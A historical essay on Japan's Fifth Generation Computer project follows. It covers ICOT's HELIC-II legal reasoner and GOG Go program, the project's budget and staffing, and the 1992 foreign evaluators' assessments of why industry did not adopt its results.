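ICOT's demonstration notes, *A Parallel Legal Reasoning System*, give the example of Mary, who is very poor and abandons her four-month-old son Tom in the street in winter. Bill finds him and drives him towards the police station, but has an accident on the way that injures Tom. Bill thinks Tom has died and leaves him in the street, where he freezes to death.

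Under the article on manslaughter by negligence, a person is guilty if their negligent act causes someone else's death. HELIC-II could apply this as a rule once all the conditions were established, but it had no rule for deciding whether Bill had been negligent. It therefore searched its old cases and found one in which Jane had deserted Ken, who had fainted, without checking his condition. One side in that case had argued that Jane was negligent. HELIC-II matched Ken's faint to Tom's injury, and Jane's failure to check on Ken to Bill's failure to check on Tom. It concluded that Bill had also been negligent in deserting Tom, and could then apply the article to him.

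HELIC-II stored both sides' arguments from old cases, so what it drew from a case was not necessarily the court's ruling. Its conclusions were arguments a lawyer might make in court, and it could produce opposing ones from the same facts.

MGTP, ICOT's parallel theorem prover, handled the statutes. It starts from the known facts, finds rules whose conditions they satisfy, adds those rules' conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. If a rule allows two alternative conclusions, MGTP copies the set of facts, adds one alternative to each copy, and continues with both. It drops any copy that contains a contradiction. Different processors can work on different copies, so the method suited ICOT's machines.

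For HELIC-II, ICOT added two features. One let MGTP treat a statement as false if it couldn't prove it, so a rule with an exception could apply unless someone established the exception. The other kept conflicting arguments, such as a plaintiff's and a defendant's, in separate copies. This resembles, on a small scale, the "worlds" the committee had wanted in its knowledge base.

HELIC-II ran more than 50 times as fast on 64 processors as on one, a very good result for a program with such irregular work. But Nitta and Wong (1993) also report, in *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications*, that with only 50 old cases in the store, comparing cases already took about 70% of the computing time, and that the system slowed down as the store grew. A real collection of precedents would be far larger.

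They report that HELIC-II could solve several cases under the Penal Code. ICOT went further, calling the system's performance significant for practical use. Neither account compares HELIC-II's conclusions with those of judges or lawyers, or gives a vocabulary size or number of rules to compare with the committee's 5,000 words and 10,000 rules. The committee also wanted communication in ordinary language, which HELIC-II managed only in its output. It could print its reasoning as sentences, but it took in a case as a network of events, people and the relations between them, not as a story like the one about Mary.

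### The Go program

Go is the one target in the table with a reasonably clear result. ICOT's program, GOG, imitated how its developers thought people play. It grouped connected stones into strings, and strings into larger groups. It then used twelve kinds of built-in Go knowledge, on matters such as standard openings, invasions and escapes, to propose moves and score each one. GOG added up the scores for each point on the board and played at the point with the highest total.

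One processor managed the game and passed large tasks to the others, such as checking whether the opponent could capture a certain string. With 16 processors, GOG chose its moves about five to seven and a half times as fast as with one. ICOT also tried a "flying corps" of processors that worked on important but less urgent problems while the opponent was thinking and reported back when they finished, perhaps several moves later.

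The single-processor version of GOG entered a tournament of eight programs in November 1991, won two games and lost three. Nitta and Wong considered it one of the best Go programs of the time but "considerably weaker than an average player", although it could beat beginners. By then ICOT was aiming for the strength of an average player, which is below first dan, and GOG had not reached that either.

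More processors alone would not close the gap. A Go player has around 150 possible moves at each turn and a chess player about 30, so looking seven moves ahead takes about 5<sup>7</sup>, or 78,000, times as much work in Go. Nitta and Wong rounded the factor of five up to ten and got ten million. They suggested that better languages for representing how people think about the game might be the answer.

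Programs eventually reached the targets for Go and for language mostly by learning from data, relying far less on hand-written rules. Dictation programs with vocabularies well above 10,000 words went on sale in the late 1990s, using statistics from recorded speech. Go programs reached first dan about ten years later, largely by playing out thousands of random games from a position and counting the wins. In 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and from playing against itself, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol. The same year, Google began to move its translation service to neural networks that learn from existing translations. Open-ended conversation took longest, and became widely available with ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models like those behind ChatGPT learn from huge amounts of text, and by 2026 a single one can translate, answer professional questions and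 hold a spoken conversation.

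## How the results were judged and why industry did not adopt them

ICOT presented its final results at an international conference in Tokyo in the first week of June 1992. The project's ten planned years had ended that March, but MITI had reviewed it partway through the final stage and added an eleventh year so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the complete system. In a summary that Kahaner passed on, Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent" by March 1992. ICOT and MITI announced at the conference that a follow-on project would run from April 1993 to March 1995.

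MITI's spending rose through the three planned stages and then fell quickly:

| Period | Fiscal years | Billion yen | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stage | 1982–84 | about 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate stage | 1985–88 | about 22 | 5.5 |
| Final stage as planned | 1989–91 | about 21 | 7 |
| Extra year | 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Follow-on project | 1993–94 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the cost of the eleven-year main project as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. That conversion uses 130 yen to the dollar, a rate from the end of the project. A dollar bought nearly twice as many yen in 1982, so the early years cost fewer dollars at the time than the conversion suggests.

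The staff shrank even faster than the budget. Shunichi Uchida, who managed research at ICOT, counted 90 people there in fiscal 1991 and another 500 at its contractors. By 1993, 40 remained at ICOT and 50 at the contractors (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*). More than 50 research themes had to be cut to a handful, chiefly moving KL1 and its main programs to ordinary Unix machines.

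### The evaluators

On June 3, during the conference, ICOT held a closed workshop to collect foreign opinions for the project's final evaluation. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 overseas guests, along with Japanese academics, computer makers and MITI officials. Ten of the guests were given ten minutes each to speak. Fuchi, whose work they were judging, chaired the workshop. The guide also describes the workshop as a chance to thank the guests for their cooperation and encouragement.

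Many of the evaluators had close ties to the project. Clark declared a "vested interest" because KL1 owed much to his work, and Shapiro had invented another of its forerunners. Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt had found in 1979 that he and Fuchi shared a vision of logic, and conceded in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that readers might consider him biased. Evan Tick of the University of Oregon had spent a year working at ICOT. Hervé Gallaire had led the early years of ECRC, a similar laboratory that three European computer makers had set up.

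Shapiro (1992) described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials. The speakers, whom he called a "Logic Programming Mafia", stood up one after another to praise the project and ask MITI to keep ICOT going. As far as he knew, they had not coordinated their talks, so he allowed that their opinions might be sensible.

The praise therefore needs some discounting, but the criticisms in the reports deserve attention, because these people understood the work and had little to gain by pointing out its weaknesses.

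### What they found

Clark thought the project had had more impact than any other in computer science and had delivered much more than he expected. But although he believed the claims in ICOT's two-page statement of achievements, he considered several of them "as yet unproven" to the world outside Japan. One was that KL1 let people quickly write programs that made full use of hundreds or thousands of processors. ICOT's own staff and contractors had written those programs. Clark wanted outsiders to be able to repeat the experiment, which they could not do without proper manuals and a worked example of a large application.

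Alain Michard, of the French institute INRIA, was probably the nearest to an outsider. He worked on user interface design and had never dealt directly with ICOT's researchers before. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), he called the parallel machine and its language valuable results, but the applications impressed him less because other groups had built similar ones on conventional computers. ICOT's applications showed that its system worked, but not what the combination of special machine, operating system, language and knowledge base added.

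Kahn suggested testing whether the parts fitted together by asking how hard it would be to connect two of them, ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, and its programs that wrote Japanese. MGTP's proofs would then come out as text that a Japanese mathematician would enjoy reading. He did not know whether someone could do this within weeks or months or whether it would take a new project.

Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, rightly asked for comparisons with the best conventional programs that the same effort could produce. The speedup that ICOT reported for HELIC-II, the legal program, compares the program only with itself, but a lawyer with a workstation would want to know whether a quite different program could do the job as well.

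In 1982, Shapiro had hoped that within ten years logic programming would be proved superior "beyond doubt" and commercial applications would be well on their way. He later concluded that ICOT had shown only that the approach was practical. He partly blamed the short time left for applications once the machines were ready, but thought it mattered more that ICOT had developed the applications in an artificial setting. He proposed 50 grants of about 10 million yen a year each for groups that needed such applications for their own work.

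Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who had helped to install ICOT's workstations there, reduced his verdict to seven answers in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992):

| Question | Stevens's answer |
|---|---|
| Can a whole computing system rest on logic programming and be useful? | Yes |
| Is it so much easier to use that people will switch at once? | No |
| Does special hardware make knowledge-based systems faster than general hardware does? | No |
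| Can the approach serve a variety of applications? | Probably yes |
| Will the world adopt it as a major alternative to object-oriented programming? | Probably no |
| Will it open up applications as important as numerical computing did in the 1950s and 1960s? | Too early to tell |
| Did the project give Japan new visibility in computer science? | Absolutely yes |

Stevens pointed out that in basic research, a negative answer is still a result. A company considering whether to sell the machines would have viewed the second, third and fifth answers differently.

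### Which goals counted

By 1992 ICOT and most of its evaluators treated a working parallel inference machine as the project's goal. Tärnlund judged ICOT's work against Fuchi's practical research plan, which centered on parallel inference, and ranked the work with the best in the world. Warren said that ICOT had reached its "foremost concrete objective" by passing 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). Critics compared the results with the machine announced in 1981, which was supposed to translate, take dictation and hold conversations.

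Bibel described several ways of judging such a project. An accountant would use the 1981 report as a checklist, a journalist would compare the results with what the public expected, and an economist would ask what they had earned. By the economist's standard the project was "a total failure", since its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. Bibel preferred to ask how the world would have differed without the project. He thought the checklist was meaningless for basic research, but said the project had met all its core targets and had dropped some less central ones for good reasons.

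Bibel also said that the public had mistaken the first report's political vision of knowledge engineering for the final targets. This is hard to accept, because JIPDEC's committee had set numerical targets for translation and speech in the same report as its target for inference speed, and readers were right to take them all as targets.

The goals narrowed early. Machine translation went to a separate government project in 1982, the year ICOT opened. Shapiro, who visited ICOT that year, still described the aim as complete systems, both hardware and software, for the major applications of the next decade. The March 1984 issue of *Computer* carried an interview with Fuchi after Moto-oka and Stone's article. When asked whether the machine's design might draw on human thinking, Fuchi answered that "at present we have only one solution", a system like predicate calculus, the formal logic on which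 logic programming is based. He said that what really went on in the brain was a rather difficult problem.

The announcement had strongly emphasized artificial intelligence and communication between people and computers. By 1986, the Canadian researcher Brian Gaines had observed in *Sixth Generation Computing* that ICOT had concentrated instead on machines for fast Prolog and for databases. He said it did no direct research on the two subjects the announcement had emphasized. That was too strong, given ICOT's work on the language program DUALS, but he was right about where most of the effort had gone.

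Gaines was introducing a proposal that a Japanese government advisory committee had submitted in March 1985, less than three years after ICOT opened, and that the press called the "sixth generation". The committee wanted research on speech, language, images, learning and human thought, starting from psychology, physiology and linguistics. According to Gaines, the proposal's applications were the same as those of the Fifth Generation.

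Furukawa's 1993 summary lists the goals the committee had supposedly proposed in 1981: a set of technologies and a parallel prototype of the planned size and speed. The list does not include translation, speech or Go.

ICOT had good reasons to narrow its work, such as dropping a speech typewriter to concentrate on parallel computing. It had a few dozen researchers at first, and the committee's plan had allowed for changes. But the dropped targets were still not met, and Furukawa's list makes the original plan look much smaller than it was. Critics also sometimes held ICOT to expectations that came from alarm abroad, such as Japanese domination of the computer market, which MITI had never promised.

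### Why companies did not take up the machines

MITI's own committee assessed the results around the end of the project. According to Uchida, the committee rated them highly as academic work but found them so far from the market's needs that computer companies could not turn them into products within a few years.

The foreign evaluators most often cited the hardware as the reason industry did not adopt the results. Warren argued that any advantage of a specialized machine soon disappears because commercial processors improve so quickly. Bibel accepted this for the present but expected specialized machines to eventually prove better, particularly for logic. The follow-on project produced evidence for Warren's argument. KLIC, the version of KL1 for ordinary computers, reached 3.7 million LIPS on a Digital workstation by Uchida's figures, at least six times the peak speed of one PIM processor.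 The workstation was newer, so the comparison reflects the rapid improvement in commercial processors that Warren described.

The special hardware also kept the software from spreading. ICOT released 77 programs free of charge in August 1992, but many of the large ones ran only on a PIM. An earlier KL1 system for Unix was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited for serious programs. Warren's group in Bristol wanted to collaborate, but the British government would fund the work only if industry paid half, and he thought British firms were unlikely to be interested while the work needed custom machines. Kahn complained that he could not find any report that defined KL1, so even a programmer with the right computer would have had trouble getting started.

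KLIC removed much of this obstacle from November 1993 by letting the software run on companies' own computers, so the follow-on project is a rough test of the explanation. If hardware had been the only obstacle, companies should then have started using the software. A year later, Uchida reported that the number of users was growing rapidly, but that they used it mainly for research and teaching. This suggests that something besides the hardware was discouraging companies, although one year is a short trial and the version for parallel machines was even newer.

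The Japanese manufacturers disappointed Gallaire most. He wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never believed in the grand plan of 1981, but had expected to see "actual use" of some of the technology by the end of the project. The manufacturers had supplied researchers and built the machines, yet they did not seem to be using the results in their own computers. Gallaire could not tell from a distance who was responsible, but he wondered whether ICOT had tried hard enough to win the manufacturers' real support. That may have been difficult after TRON and SIGMA, two other Japanese computing projects that had asked for the industry's help.

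Tick thought the manufacturers had benefited somewhat, because building the PIMs had given them experience in designing processors. But he admitted that they could presumably have gained the same experience by building a more conventional machine.

Warren put much of the blame on KL1, which required programmers to arrange the parallel work themselves. He thought this effort was worthwhile only for very heavy computations, and that programmers should first make those run as fast as possible on one processor, probably in a much lower-level language than KL1. For everything else, he thought people would rather have the computer find the parallelism. He concluded that KL1 was too low-level for most users but too high-level to serve as the foundation for other languages.

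Warren had a stake in the comparison, because his group was developing a rival, Andorra-I, which combined Prolog's automatic search with the main features of KL1. But Clark agreed that such a language would by then have been a better starting point. He defended ICOT's choice as right at the time, because no other kind of logic language could then both run efficiently on many processors and express an operating system. Gallaire thought it was too early to say whether Andorra would work on very large problems. Warren's criticism of KL1 as a language for users is convincing, but in 1992 he could not yet show that Andorra-I would have done better at ICOT's scale.

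The market for artificial intelligence had not grown as investors had hoped, and many companies had left it. Kahn thought it was held back by people's limited ability to describe new problems in a form a computer could work with, rather than by hardware or software. This explanation had little to do with ICOT's decisions. With HELIC-II, for example, someone had to turn every legal case into a network of events and relations before the program could start, and a cheaper PIM or a better KL1 would not have removed that work. Kahn's explanation seems the most fundamental of those offered, because it would also account for the modest commercial use of expert systems on ordinary computers.

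Several evaluators also criticized how MITI organized the research. Warren thought that fixed stages, dates and hardware deliverables suited industrial development better than basic research, and that ICOT suffered because it could not choose most of its own staff. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, called a fixed project period extremely "counter-creative". They also described a staffing dilemma, because research needs experienced people to stay but companies learn most when those people return to them. Bibel, however, admired the project for keeping its long-range goals unchanged for so long. ICOT did change its mind about data flow and Prolog, so the plan was less rigid about methods than about dates and machines.

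### The case for the project

Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that the project's real success was the people it trained, a success few foreigners had been able to see. By his account, ICOT brought together engineers from rival companies, connected them with universities, gave them electronic mail and expected them to publish abroad, none of which was normal in Japanese corporate research in the early 1980s. An unusually high proportion earned doctorates. Some changed employers or moved to universities, which surprised companies used to lifetime employment. Tick admitted that his opinions were unsubstantiated, but Uchida's figures lend them some support. About 30 researchers from the project moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993.

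Japan's standing in computer science had also risen. Michard recalled that ten or fifteen years earlier foreign researchers had hardly recognized the country as a partner, although they knew a few individuals. Even Stevens, who answered "no" to special hardware, did not doubt that Japan's standing had improved. The project had also prompted foreign governments and companies to fund research, and Clark said he owed his professorship to the interest it had aroused. Raising Japan's prestige through original research had been one of the project's aims from the start. It is much harder to say whether this was worth 54 billion yen.

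Bibel concluded from ICOT's software that logic made programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude". PIMOS alone had about 133,000 lines of code, and ICOT had produced most of its KL1 programs in about two and a half years. This was an unusual amount of parallel software for the time. But ICOT had several hundred people to write it, and nobody had written the same programs in a conventional language for comparison, so the figures cannot establish so large a gain.

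MGTP produced a firmer result. ICOT and researchers at the Australian National University used it to settle open problems about quasigroups, mathematical structures whose multiplication tables contain every element exactly once in each row and column. The results were new mathematics, and other researchers could check them whatever they thought of the PIM.

The free software spread widely for its time. By the end of 1994, people at about 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded some 12,000 files, 40% of them to Japan and 30% to the United States, though many of these people may never have run a program. Michard had proposed the number of outside users as the clearest sign of success, and hoped that ICOT's software might repeat the success of Unix within five to ten years if MITI supported a permanent team to maintain it. Kahn had warned that researchers regard software as dead once it has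 gone 18 months without a change. ICOT's research center closed in March 1995, leaving its former members to maintain the programs over the Internet. Several Japanese universities took the PIMs.
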